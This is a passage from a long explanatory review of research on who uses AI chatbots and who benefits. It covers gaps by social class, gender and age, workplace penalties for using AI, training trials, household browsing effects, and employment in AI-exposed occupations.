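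The requests in that study were synthetic, but *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) uses 6,482 requests that 1,000 native English speakers in Britain and the United States said they had sent to chatbots. Participants placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder, which the researchers divided into lower, middle and upper.

| | Lower | Middle | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per request | 27.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 |
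| Concreteness of the words (1 = abstract, 5 = concrete) | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 |
| Requests with greetings or similar phrases | 6.3% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Requests with technical jargon | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.9% |

The difference in length between the lower and upper groups is statistically significant. The upper group's wording is also more abstract, a difference that is statistically significant but tiny. The differences in greetings and jargon could be due to chance, although the paper's abstract presents the difference in greetings as a finding. The topics differed more visibly. On money, the lower group asked how to reduce their debts, while the upper group asked how long to invest.

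Bassignana and colleagues didn't look at the answers, so we can't tell from their data whether anyone got worse ones. They suggest that models may respond better to abstract or sophisticated wording. The opposite is also plausible, because a longer and more concrete request can give the chatbot more information about what the person needs. In the Argentine experiment, people who gave more detailed instructions tended to score higher, although there the more educated people gave the more detailed instructions.

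Differences in topic may matter more than differences in wording. People in the upper group more often used chatbots for summarizing, mathematics and coding, for which developers have many tests with agreed answers. People in the lower group more often wanted general knowledge, ideas or conversation, which are harder to grade. If developers improve what they can measure, chatbots could improve more slowly at the tasks the lower group uses them for, but the study did not test this.

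### A worse answer can still be a bigger gain

Ma and colleagues estimated that people who searched less in English gained more from each use of ChatGPT. They measured the gain over a search engine, so this can be true even if models answer less fluent requests worse. Suppose we grade the help people get out of 10. A fluent English speaker gets 7 from a search engine and 9 from a chatbot, while someone with weak English gets 3 and 7. The person with weak English gets a chatbot answer 2 points worse than the fluent speaker's, but gains 4 points by using the chatbot, compared with the fluent speaker's 2.

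The numbers are invented, and neither kind of study can provide the real ones, because the browsing records don't show how good anyone's answers were and the chatbot tests don't measure how the same people would have done with a search engine.

If the example is right, she already gains more than he does, but a chatbot that answered them both equally well would raise her gain from 4 points to 6.

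## Trials of training, information and permission to use AI

Even a chatbot that answers everyone equally well doesn't help people who never use it. Information should help groups that use chatbots less because they don't know what the tools can do, and training should help those that lack practice. Neither will do much for people who don't want to use AI, or who expect their bosses or colleagues to think less of them for using it.

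### Telling Danish workers how much time they could save

Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed about 18,000 Danes in 11 occupations, from teaching to software development, between November 2023 and January 2024. Statistics Denmark invited about 100,000 people through their official digital mailboxes, but only 18 percent completed the survey. The researchers linked the answers to records of age, earnings and work history. To check for bias, they randomly varied the prize for taking part. Bigger prizes brought in more people but hardly changed the answers.

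About 40 percent of the workers had used ChatGPT for work. Women were 16 percentage points less likely to have used it than men in the same occupation. The gap narrowed to 14 points after the researchers adjusted for age, experience, earnings and wealth, and to 12 when they also compared people in the same workplace with similar tasks.

Women and men both thought ChatGPT could halve their own time on about a third of their tasks, but women had used it for only 13 percent of those tasks and men for 23 percent. People who had never used ChatGPT expected it to halve their time on 31 percent of tasks, compared with 33 percent among people who had. Yet only 3 percent of those who had never used it planned to use it for those tasks in the next two weeks.

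This is hard to reconcile with the idea that non-users stay away because they underrate the tool, but it doesn't rule out belief traps among people who tried ChatGPT and gave up. Women were also less sure of their estimates than men. Adjusting for this reduced the gender gap in use from 11.8 to 10.4 points, so uncertainty may explain a little of it. Ma and colleagues' model doesn't allow for such an effect.

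Humlum and Vestergaard then ran an experiment with about 12,000 of the workers, who had each judged whether ChatGPT could halve an average colleague's time on six typical tasks. A random half saw their answers next to expert ratings, with a sentence or two of explanation, and the other half saw only their own answers. The expert ratings came from a GPT model and matched the researchers' own ratings on all 66 tasks.

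Seeing the experts' verdicts immediately reduced the gap between workers' opinions and the experts' by about 15 percent. The reduction was 22 percent among women and 9 percent among men, but two weeks later it was 8 or 9 percent for both. During those two weeks, workers who had seen the verdicts were no more likely to use ChatGPT than those who had not.

This result is weaker evidence against providing information than it seems, because workers' opinions changed so little. Judging by how closely opinion and use were related before the experiment, the change in opinion should have raised use by only one or two percentage points for a worker who had underrated ChatGPT on all six tasks. About 4,000 participants answered the follow-up survey, too few to detect an effect of that size. The experts' assessments were also discouraging for workers who had overrated ChatGPT. So the experiment shows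 that a few sentences from experts won't do much to close the gender gap, but not that information is useless.

### What Danish workers said stood in their way

Humlum and Vestergaard also asked workers why they didn't plan to use ChatGPT for tasks they thought it would let them do in half the time. The table shows the answers of workers who hadn't seen the experts' assessments. Workers could give more than one reason.

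| Reason | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| I would need training first | 37% | 48% |
| My employer restricts its use | 41% | 30% |
| Confidential data | 31% | 26% |
| It would make the work less enjoyable | 11% | 11% |
| Fear of being replaced | 8% | 7% |
| Fear of becoming dependent on it | 8% | 6% |

Women most often said they needed training, while men most often cited their employer's rules. Older, more experienced and lower-paid workers were more likely to say they needed training. This demand is a little surprising, because ChatGPT takes instructions in ordinary language. Half of the people who had never used it said they needed training, compared with about 30 percent of those who had, which suggests that some of the demand comes from reluctance to try it. Others may know how to use ChatGPT but not how to fit it into their jobs.

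The researchers didn't list worry about colleagues' opinions as a possible reason, so the table can't show how common it was. The survey also covers only ChatGPT's first year. In PsyPost's *New research reveals staggering gender gap in ChatGPT adoption*, Humlum cautions that the inequalities could narrow or widen as more workers start using the tools.

### Permission and bans in Norway

Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, asked 595 students at a leading Norwegian business school to imagine taking a course on environmental policy. They told a random half that the professor explicitly allowed ChatGPT and the rest that the professor forbade it. The table shows the share who said they were likely or very likely to use it during the course.

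| | Men | Women | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT allowed | 87.3% | 82.8% | 4.5 |
| ChatGPT forbidden | 66.7% | 45.6% | 21.1 |

The small gap between women and men when the professor allowed ChatGPT could be due to chance. Banning it cut women's intended use by 37 points and men's by 21.

Women with the best admission grades reacted most strongly to a ban. When the professor allowed ChatGPT, they intended to use it as much as men did, but when the professor banned it, they mostly intended not to. Among men, the ban had about the same effect whatever their grades. In real life, fewer than 55 percent of the women in the top three-fifths for grades used AI regularly, compared with 88 percent in the bottom two-fifths. Among men, the figure was at least 75 percent at every level.

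Lack of skill doesn't explain why women with top grades held back from using AI. The researchers showed the students a well-known optical illusion and asked them to write a prompt that would get ChatGPT to name it, then ran each prompt 50 times. Men did better overall, but in the top fifth for grades, women's prompts worked 46 percent of the time and men's 39 percent.

The results for top students are based on very few people. 328 students gave a valid grade, and 145 of them were women, so each fifth contains about 29 women, or about 15 for each version of the course. Carvajal and colleagues hadn't planned these comparisons in advance.

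Women may also be less willing than men to admit that they would break a rule, even in an anonymous survey. Carvajal and colleagues doubt this because women's answers varied so much with their grades. But they suggest that women with top grades may care more about how professors see them, which might make these women the least willing to admit to cheating.

The experiment had no version in which the professor said nothing about AI, so it can't show whether explicit permission has more effect than silence. There is some hint that it does. Men were more likely than women to use AI "all the time" before the school published clear rules on AI in December 2023, but there was no such gap among students surveyed afterwards. However, the later group was smaller and made up of different students, and men were still much more likely to pay for a subscription. Time at university could also matter, because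 the gap in regular use came mostly from a first-year course in which only 34 percent of the women were regular users, compared with at least 85 percent of women in later years.

The Danish and Norwegian answers may be consistent, even though men in Denmark cited their employer's rules more often than women did. The Danish question covered only tasks for which people had no plans to use ChatGPT. If many men are put off only by a firm rule, while many women already hold back because they feel untrained, then men who stay away will cite rules more often than women who do, even if women obey them more.

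### Lower ratings for the same work

People who have permission to use AI may still expect others to think less of them for it. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), 1,026 engineers judged the same piece of code, which they were told another engineer had written either with or without AI. Those who thought the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9 percent lower. According to LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, the penalty was 6 percent for men and 13 percent for women.

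Code written with AI help reveals less about the engineer's own ability, so a lower rating isn't necessarily prejudice. But this applies equally to men and women, so it can't justify a penalty twice as large for women.

According to the paper's abstract, the penalty was also larger for older workers. But according to Dataconomy's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025), the experiment varied only the use of AI and the author's gender, so it is unclear what the age result is based on.

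The study set out to explain low use of an AI coding assistant at a large technology company. Twelve months after the company introduced the assistant, only 41 percent of its 28,698 engineers had tried it, despite heavy spending on training and support, according to TBS Graduates' *The hidden cost of using AI at work*. The figure was 31 percent among women and 39 percent among engineers over 40. HR Reporter's *Competence penalty* reports that the gap in adoption between men and women grew from 4 to 12 percentage points over the same period. Among engineers who used the assistant, the typical woman sent 222 requests and the typical man 327. But the correlation between gender and the number of requests was only 0.03, so men's and women's usage overlapped almost completely.

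*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) also found a penalty, in four experiments with 4,439 people. In one of them, 1,215 people read about imaginary employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the ones who used AI as lazier, less competent and less independent. The researchers varied the employee's age, gender and occupation across 384 descriptions, and PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* quotes Reif as surprised that the penalty didn't depend on any of them.

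Both studies find a penalty, but their results differ on whether it is larger for women or older workers. Both may be right if engineers doubt women's competence at coding more than the public doubts women's competence at work in general. The difference could also be due to chance, because studies of about 1,000 people are too small to compare two groups' penalties precisely.

The résumé study that Fortune reported can't settle the question either. All 1,000 British participants saw a résumé written with AI, under a man's or a woman's name. Without a version written by hand, the study can't separate a penalty for using AI from ordinary prejudice against women. The most striking result was that 97 percent of the youngest men approved of "James's" résumé, while 76 percent rated "Emily's" as strong. That result must rest on few people, because young men are a small part of any sample of 1,000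 adults.

Carvajal and colleagues found an advantage for AI skills rather than a penalty when they asked 1,143 Norwegian managers to score profiles of imaginary graduates. Women with top grades scored 7.6 percent higher if they listed expertise in generative AI instead of Microsoft Office, but men with top grades did not benefit. In another question, 65 percent of managers said they would promote a worker who had become more productive by using AI. Managers may value AI skills and still think less of someone who used AI to help produce their work.

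None of these experiments shows that the penalty keeps people from using AI. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) found that employees expect the penalty. They are partly right, because people who didn't use AI themselves were less willing to hire someone who did. But employees could respond by hiding their use instead of giving it up. Few of the American non-users in Pew's survey gave other people's judgment as a reason for not using AI, though people may not like to admit this worry.

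### Offers of help and training

In Kenya, researchers offered more than 17,000 adults help with getting ChatGPT, and women were still 13.1 percent less likely than men to adopt it, according to eWeek. *Are women missing out on AI*, a researcher's blog post, also mentions a WhatsApp experiment in which women were 14 percent less likely than men to ask an AI for advice. Neither result shows whether equal access narrowed the gap, because that would require a comparison with people who got no offer.

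Training people to write better requests can make a large difference to what they learn. In a trial reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), 95 undergraduates studied construction engineering, a subject new to them, using lecture slides alone, slides with an AI assistant, or slides with the assistant and a structured method for writing requests. On a test taken without AI, students taught the method scored 0.86 standard deviations (SD) higher than those with slides alone, while students with the assistant but not the method scored 0.09 SD higher. Each group had only about 32 students, so the true benefit of combining the method with the assistant could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 1.4 SD. The trial was also too small to compare men with women.

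Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026), in *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, ran a larger experiment in which 572 students studied an unfamiliar topic by browsing the web, using AI, or using AI with guidance, then took an exam without AI. Access to AI had no overall effect, which agrees with the smaller trial's result for students who had the assistant but no method. Both trials measured short-term learning, not whether people went on using AI.

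Google reports that a few hours of training doubled daily use of AI in pilots that it ran and evaluated itself. Among women over 55, the share using AI weekly rose from 17 to 56 percent within three months of the training, and the share using it daily rose from 9 to 29 percent.

The rise is too large to come only from the general spread of AI, since use among American adults grew by roughly 3 points every three months in Pew's surveys. But Google has an interest in the result because it sells AI products, and people who agree to training may already be ready to start using AI. Dropouts could matter even more. If half of the women didn't answer the later survey and use among them had stayed at 17 percent, the true figure would be about 37 percent, not 56. Google's claim that workers save more than 122 hours a year is weaker still, because it comes from the workers' own estimates.

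HR Reporter's *AI training alone won't close gender gap in workplace adoption* describes a report by the Prosperity Project, a Canadian non-profit, which found that training raised AI use among men but had no measurable effect among women. Google found the opposite. Employers often choose whom to train, and workers often choose whether to attend, so either result could reflect who took part. The women in the two reports may also have had different reasons for not using AI. The Prosperity Project recommends that employers let staff experiment without risk to their careers, which would help if fear of judgment holds women back more than lack of skill does.

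Training would also do little for people who object to AI itself. UNLEASH's opinion article *Women aren't behind on AI. They're ahead on caution required for innovation* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by University of British Columbia researchers in which the gender gap almost vanished when participants could be sure that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. If that gap was in willingness to use AI, and not just in approval of it, some women are avoiding AI because of what it might do to others, and a course on writing prompts wouldn't address that.

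### Compared with 200 to 400 early uses

In Ma and colleagues' simulation, a slow learner needed 200 to 400 uses of ChatGPT before her risk of a belief trap fell close to the best-placed user's. Google's few hours of training involved far less practice. A person making one request every two minutes would make 90 in a three-hour course. Asking one question a day afterwards would add about 90 more in three months, while asking one a week would add about 13.

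If Google's figures are roughly right, many older women became regular users with much less practice than the amount recommended from the simulation. This is consistent with the model, in which most people are fast learners. But the training may also have worked for a reason unrelated to practice, since staff whose employer puts on a course learn that they are allowed to use AI and that their colleagues use it.

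The Norwegian experiment suggests that this could matter a great deal. A single sentence from an imaginary professor changed women's intended use by 37 points, without any practice. But most of those students had already used ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence about people who have never tried it. For them, the Danish answers suggest that practice, or at least help with the first attempts, would matter more.

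Carvajal and colleagues also found that 71 percent of men but only 55 percent of women kept trying when ChatGPT's first answer wasn't what they wanted. People who ask again will often get a better answer and form a fairer idea of what the tool can do. If women stop sooner because nobody has told them that a second attempt often works, they could learn this from a short course much faster than from 200 uses. But they may also stop sooner because they have less use for the answer.

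Two registered trials are designed to separate some of these explanations. *Making Workers AI Ready* (2026), registered in April 2026, will test behavioral ways of getting workers to use AI. In *Moving Laggards*, researchers will randomly assign workers to training, nudges (light prompts to use AI), both or neither. If the nudges work as well as the training, the workers probably lacked encouragement more than skill. The researchers will also count the messages workers send to Google's Gemini and to AI tools overall, to measure how much use the training leads to and whether workers who take up one tool use another less.

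## Effects on time, work and pay outside the laboratory

Training or clear permission may get more people to use chatbots, but that won't necessarily change how they spend their time or what they earn. To measure any change, researchers need to know what users would have done and earned without a chatbot. Outside an experiment, they have to estimate this from non-users, who differ from users in other ways too.

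### Who used ChatGPT at home

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses browsing records from 2021 to 2024 for more than 200,000 American households that let Comscore, a company that measures web audiences, record every site they visited on their home computers. The table covers the 42,886 households in the main analysis, weighted to match the income and age of American internet users. The last column shows how much of their 2021 browsing was on sites that ChatGPT could largely replace.

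| Households | Had used ChatGPT, late 2023 | Had used ChatGPT, late 2024 | Replaceable browsing in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.3% | 16.3% | 10.7% |
| Lower income | 7.1% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Middle income | 8.1% | 14.3% | 10.5% |
| Higher income | 12.0% | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Youngest | 14.1% | 24.1% | 11.7% |
| Middle-aged | 11.3% | 21.0% | 11.2% |
| Oldest | 6.3% | 10.6% | 9.9% |

Stanford University's *Younger, wealthier households are pulling ahead on AI's benefits* compares 24 percent of households headed by someone 34 or younger with 11 percent of older ones, but the 11 percent covers only the oldest of three age groups. The middle group was at 21 percent, so the big drop comes later in life, as in Pew's survey.

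Blank and colleagues say the divide in ChatGPT use is widening, which is true in percentage points but less clear in ratios. Between late 2023 and late 2024, the gap between the youngest and oldest households grew from 7.8 to 13.5 points, and the gap between higher- and lower-income households grew from 4.9 to 7.0. The youngest households were about 2.2 times as likely as the oldest to have used ChatGPT in 2023 and 2.3 times as likely in 2024. For income, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.5.

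The last column helps to show whether older households had less use for ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues had a language model list five main activities for each of about 160,000 websites and judge which ones ChatGPT could do or help with. They counted a site as replaceable if ChatGPT could do or help with at least four of the five, as with Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet. Households that had spent more time on such sites were more likely to adopt ChatGPT. At the rate the researchers found, however, the difference in browsing between the youngest and oldest households accounts for only about 0.3 points of the 13.5-point gap in adoption. Browsing in 2021 is an incomplete guide to who would find ChatGPT useful, since it doesn't show who writes a lot of letters, but it gives little reason to think older households didn't adopt ChatGPT because they didn't have much use for it.

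### What adopters did with their time

Blank and colleagues used each household's replaceable browsing in 2021 to predict whether it would adopt ChatGPT, because comparing adopters with everyone else would be misleading. Someone who loses her job in 2023 may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, though ChatGPT didn't cause the extra browsing. Losing that job can't have affected what she read in 2021. The researchers compared changes in browsing between 2022 and 2024 among households in the same income group, age group and metropolitan area, and attributed the whole difference between more and less exposed households to ChatGPT.

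By this method, adopting ChatGPT made a household spend about 4.5 times as long on leisure sites, such as Facebook and Twitch, but hardly changed its time on productive sites, such as search engines, shops and study platforms. Total browsing rose about 3.5-fold. The leisure share of browsing rose by 31 percentage points and the productive share fell by 21.

These effects are too large to take literally. Households one standard deviation higher in replaceable browsing were 2.5 points more likely to have used ChatGPT, and their leisure browsing grew about 4 percent more. The method attributes the whole 4 percent to the 2.5 extra adopters in every hundred households, which implies that each of them changed enormously. It also magnifies any other difference between the households. If 1 of the 4 percentage points would have happened anyway, the estimate falls from 4.5 times to about 3. Sampling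 error alone leaves a range of 1.1 to 18 times.

Some of the evidence supports a real effect. More and less exposed households didn't differ significantly in the year before ChatGPT's release, and their leisure browsing diverged mostly in 2024, when adoption surged. But it is unclear where the extra leisure time came from. Blank and colleagues argue that ChatGPT sped up chores and freed time for leisure, yet households spent as long on productive sites as before. The extra hours must have come from time the records don't cover, such as offline activities or phone use. A family that moved its evening scrolling from a phone to a laptop would therefore appear to have gained free time.

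### Where the 176 percent comes from

According to Stanford University's article, households became up to 176 percent more efficient at productive tasks. Blank and colleagues inferred the figure in three steps, without timing any tasks.

When households' total browsing rose 10 percent for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, their leisure browsing grew by about 14 percent and their productive browsing by about 9 percent. These estimates rely on local rainfall as a source of such increases, since rain keeps people indoors.

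They calculated that, given the jump in leisure browsing, adopters' productive browsing should have become about 2.8 times as long, but it grew by only 1 percent.

Finally, Blank and colleagues assumed that the whole shortfall arose because ChatGPT made productive tasks faster. Dividing 2.8 by 1.01 gives about 2.76, or 176 percent more. If ChatGPT also made leisure more rewarding, the figure is lower. They prefer a range of 76 to 176 percent, but other assumptions in their table give estimates as low as 1 percent.

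A bigger problem is that none of these percentages is the gain in speed. In the model, people who can do chores faster also do more of them, so their time on chores falls by less than the gain in speed. The published figures, which the paper calls "scaled," leave this out. To convert them,

speed-up = (1 + published gain)^(1 ÷ (1 − η))

where η measures how much extra work people take on. If η is 0, they do the same chores and finish sooner. If it is 1, they do so much more that they spend as long as before. Under the assumptions that Blank and colleagues prefer, η is about 0.84. The 76 percent then means that households did productive tasks about 32 times as fast, and the 176 percent means about 500 times as fast.

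Every combination of assumptions in Blank and colleagues' table implies a speed-up of at least 23 times. In their own example of a dramatic saving, a leaking faucet, ChatGPT replaces 20 to 30 minutes of browsing with less than two, a speed-up of 10 to 15 times. The average across all productive browsing can't plausibly be higher than that. So something other than time savings must explain most of the change in browsing, and the 176 percent shouldn't be compared with the gains of about 25 to 56 percent that they cite from workplace experiments.

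Their evidence on what people used ChatGPT for is stronger. In the 30 minutes around each visit, users spent 80 percent of their time on productive sites, compared with 55 percent for similar households that never used ChatGPT. Study platforms, the design site Canva and the job sites LinkedIn and Indeed were unusually common. Much of this looks like schoolwork, which may partly explain why young households adopted first.

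Blank and colleagues estimated one effect for all adopters, so their conclusion that younger and richer households benefit more depends entirely on how many of them adopted. If older adopters gain less per use, as Ma and colleagues estimated, the gap in benefit is wider than the gap in adoption. The records are for whole households, so they can't show whether the man or the woman in a couple got the extra leisure.

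### The same exposure can help or replace

Researchers who study jobs rarely know which workers use a chatbot, so most rely on occupational exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could affect. They can't tell from this score who benefits. If a chatbot can draft half of a clinic's replies to patients, the clinic could let its two receptionists spend more time with people at the desk or lay off one of them, and the score would be the same in both cases.

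Workers whose jobs are exposed to generative AI may also lack access to it. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites estimates by the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank that generative AI could affect 26 to 38 percent of jobs in Latin America, with only 2 to 5 percent at serious risk of automation. About 17 million jobs in which AI could raise productivity are held by people without adequate digital access.

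Low exposure also has drawbacks. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026) finds that Indian graduates from historically disadvantaged castes hold less exposed jobs than other graduates. For the lowest castes, the gap is widest among people aged 15 to 30. Female graduates mostly work in teaching and health, which every index rates as unexposed. Their jobs are safer from replacement, but these women also miss out on work that AI could make more productive.

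The scores also depend on judgment. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) used seven AI models to rate 18,796 combinations of occupation and task. Its largest disagreement with the leading index from 2023 was over how much weight to give tasks that AI could speed up only with software that nobody has built yet, and no data can settle which weight is right. The new index counts fewer exposed workers than the older one if it uses the older index's weight, and more if only direct exposure counts.

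### Exposure in women's and men's jobs

In an ILO study described by eTrade for all, 29 percent of female-dominated occupations are exposed to generative AI, compared with 16 percent of male-dominated ones. In the categories with the highest risk of automation, the shares are 16 percent for female-dominated occupations and 3 percent for male-dominated ones. 7News adds that 28 percent of occupations with a more even mix, which make up three-fifths of the total, are exposed. Male-dominated occupations therefore stand out for their low overall exposure, because construction and skilled trades involve little that a chatbot can do.

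These percentages are shares of occupations, not workers, so an occupation with a few thousand workers counts as much as one with millions. Results for workers vary. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, finds that men and women face about the same exposure overall. *AI transformation potential impacts both men and women in the labor market* (Sondergeld, Wrohlich and Redelings, 2026) finds no clear link in Germany between how much AI could transform an occupation and its share of women. But *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) reports that women are more exposed than men in most of 138 countries. The largest exceptions are countries where many women work in farming.

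Part of the disagreement comes from treating all exposure alike. The OECD notes that women are underrepresented in the most exposed jobs, such as science professional and chief executive, but overrepresented in clerical work, particularly if they have no higher education. A payroll clerk, unlike a chief executive, usually doesn't decide how a company uses AI.

People who lose an exposed job also differ in how easily they can find another. Researchers quoted in CBS News' *AI poses bigger threat in jobs with more women, study finds* estimate that about 70 percent of workers in exposed roles could move to a job with similar pay. These workers are typically in fields like marketing, finance and science.

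### Job growth for men and women

Some newer studies measure what has happened to jobs as well as what AI might do to them. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), a Pew analysis, uses a monthly government survey to compare employment in 2017–19 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026. Pew scored 480 occupations from 0 to 3.5 by how much generative AI could do or help with their important tasks. Construction laborers score 0.70, bank tellers 1.64 and accountants 3.09, according to *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026).

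Employment grew about 9 percent in the most exposed occupations and fell about 3 percent in the least exposed, so there is no sign of general job losses from AI. But men got nearly all of the growth in the most exposed occupations, where their employment rose by 17.8 percent and women's by 0.5 percent. In the least exposed occupations, men's employment fell by 4.9 percent and women's barely changed. The table shows how employment growth changed with each extra point of exposure.

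| Workers | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All | +6.3% | +0.2% |
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% | +0.7% |

The table implies that, among people with no more than a high school diploma, women's employment fell by about 18 percent in an occupation with an exposure score of 3 relative to one with a score of 1, while men's rose by about 18 percent. Among graduates, exposure was not significantly linked to employment growth for either sex.

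Adkins (2026), in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*, points out that the gains apply to a relatively small share of less educated men, because these men are concentrated in less exposed work such as truck driving, construction and moving freight. Women with the same schooling are more likely to be secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives, so the losses matter more for them.

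Pew doesn't claim that AI caused any of this. Employment is a poor measure of who uses AI, and much else happened between the two periods, including a pandemic. Computers had been taking over clerical work for decades, and if that had continued, less educated women would have lost ground in exposed jobs even without ChatGPT.

Payroll data also suggest that AI is not the main cause. Fortune (2026) reports that women's entry-level jobs grew more slowly than men's in the records of 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. Women are twice as likely as men to work in highly exposed jobs, but the gap in growth was about the same at every level of exposure. If AI were causing the gap, it should widen as exposure rises, as it does in Pew's data. Pew counted workers of all ages and Fortune only those at entry level, so both could be right if AI, or something that happened alongside it, mostly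 affected older women in clerical jobs.

### Young workers

The best-known evidence that AI has reduced employment concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen 16 percent relative to others, after allowing for changes at each firm. Employment of experienced workers was stable.

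The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, with data through June, reports that employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19 percent below where it would be had it kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed ones. This gap is relative, so it can be larger than the actual fall in employment. If, for example, each group started with 100 workers and the less exposed group grew to 110, a 19 percent gap would put the exposed group at 89, down 11 percent. Most of the gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs.

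The revision also separates occupations by how people use AI in them. Young people's employment fell in occupations where AI mainly does the work itself, while employment was flat or rising where it mainly assists, especially for experienced workers. This is the best evidence so far that the effect on jobs depends on whether AI assists workers or replaces them, though the availability of workers to hire may also influence how employers and workers use AI.

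Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the results as early indicators, not as proof that AI caused the gap. The gap persists when they leave out technology firms or allow for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education, as it would if employers had cut back on hiring graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Some of the differences in growth also began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) notes that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger also found a fall in junior employment.

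*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses a national survey and finds that unemployment among recent graduates didn't spike in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also didn't rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added almost two percentage points to the rate but didn't change the conclusion.

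These findings are compatible, because a graduate who fails to get a job as a junior programmer and works in a café instead still counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu would see no change, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues would see one fewer young worker in an exposed occupation. Fairlie and Wu's survey also includes far fewer young graduates than ADP's records, so it could miss a modest effect.

Young adults use chatbots most often, but they are also the only age group for which researchers have found this kind of shortfall in jobs. Young people who use ChatGPT every day may save time on each job application but have fewer jobs to apply for, while older clerks who have never used it may not have been harmed so far.

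### Pay and hours

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked survey answers from about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of earnings and hours. They compared changes in pay and hours between workers who used chatbots and those who didn't, and between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that didn't. They found no significant effect on pay or hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects of more than one or two percent. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, or roughly an hour a week.

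Even if using ChatGPT raised earnings by 2 percent, the 16-point gap in use between Danish men and women would have widened the gap in average pay by only about 0.3 percentage points. The Danish comparison supports a causal claim better than most, because the researchers could check whether users' pay was already growing faster before ChatGPT. But the data end in 2024, when chatbots could do much less than they can now, and many employers adjust pay slowly.

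Base pay has hardly responded in the American payroll records either. But these records cover only people with jobs, so they miss the wages lost by people without them. If firms employ 19 percent fewer young people at the same pay, average pay doesn't change, but young people as a group earn 19 percent less from those jobs. Base pay also excludes bonuses.

Workers may not turn the time they save into leisure. Blank and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jiang, Park and colleagues in which people in occupations more exposed to generative AI worked longer hours. The study compared occupations rather than users and non-users of AI, so other changes in those occupations could explain part of the result.

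Using AI may also pay less for women than for men. Seo and Chung argue in *When AI Met Gender* that women who use AI are penalized because others judge them less competent, and that unpaid care leaves women less time to learn it. The experiment in which engineers rated the same code supports the first claim, but it measured ratings, not wages. No study described here estimates how using a chatbot affects pay separately for women and men, or for people with different amounts of schooling.

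### Programmers and students

Programmers' output is easier to measure than most people's because they leave public records of their work. According to Cruces and colleagues, a 2026 study by Daniotti and colleagues of more than 160,000 software developers found that AI mainly raised the output of experienced developers, with little benefit for those early in their careers. Daniotti and colleagues estimated from the code how much of it AI had written. Developers chose when to use AI, so a busy stretch could raise both their use and their output. That weakens the causal claim, though it doesn't explain why the gains would go mainly to experienced developers.

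Experiments inside companies suggest the opposite. Cruces and colleagues also describe three field experiments, led by Cui, with 4,867 developers. Access to an AI coding assistant raised the number of tasks they completed by 26 percent on average, and less experienced developers gained more. Because access was randomly assigned, these experiments are better evidence of the assistant's effect in those firms than the study by Daniotti and colleagues. That study looked at public code, where people give beginners suitable tasks or review their work only if they choose to. Beginners may need that support to benefit from AI, but neither study tested this.

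In a 2024 study, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared developers' coding activity before and after Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023. Cruces and colleagues list the study among those in which experienced people benefit more from AI, but they also say that experienced developers' lead over others widened after the ban. If ChatGPT had helped experienced developers more, the ban should have narrowed that lead. Because their description contradicts their classification, the study as they describe it can't be counted as evidence for either side.

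Chatbots can quickly correct the English of students who write in a second language, but how much these students benefit may depend on how well off their families are. A 2024 study by Yu and colleagues, which Blank and colleagues cite, found that university students' writing improved after ChatGPT's release. The gap between students with stronger and weaker language backgrounds narrowed, but mostly among those from better-off families.

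Yu and colleagues compared students' writing before and after the release of ChatGPT and did not observe who used it. Other changes in those years, including the end of pandemic teaching, could have contributed to the improvement. Better coursework also doesn't prove that students write better, because ChatGPT may have written some of it.

### Ethnicity

None of these studies of time, jobs, pay or output reports effects by ethnicity. Comscore's demographic records cover household income, age, size and location. Pew reports its job growth results by gender and education, and the research on young workers reports results by age.

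Pew Research Center, using data for 2022, found that 31 percent of foreign-born workers in the United States were in the jobs least exposed to AI and 15 percent were in the most exposed. It noted that about half of foreign-born workers are Hispanic. *AI poses greater job threat to women than men, shows study* (Sharma, 2026) summarizes an American nonprofit's report that White, Latina, American Indian and Alaska Native women are the most exposed. Like the figures on gender, these figures don't measure whether AI helped or replaced anyone.

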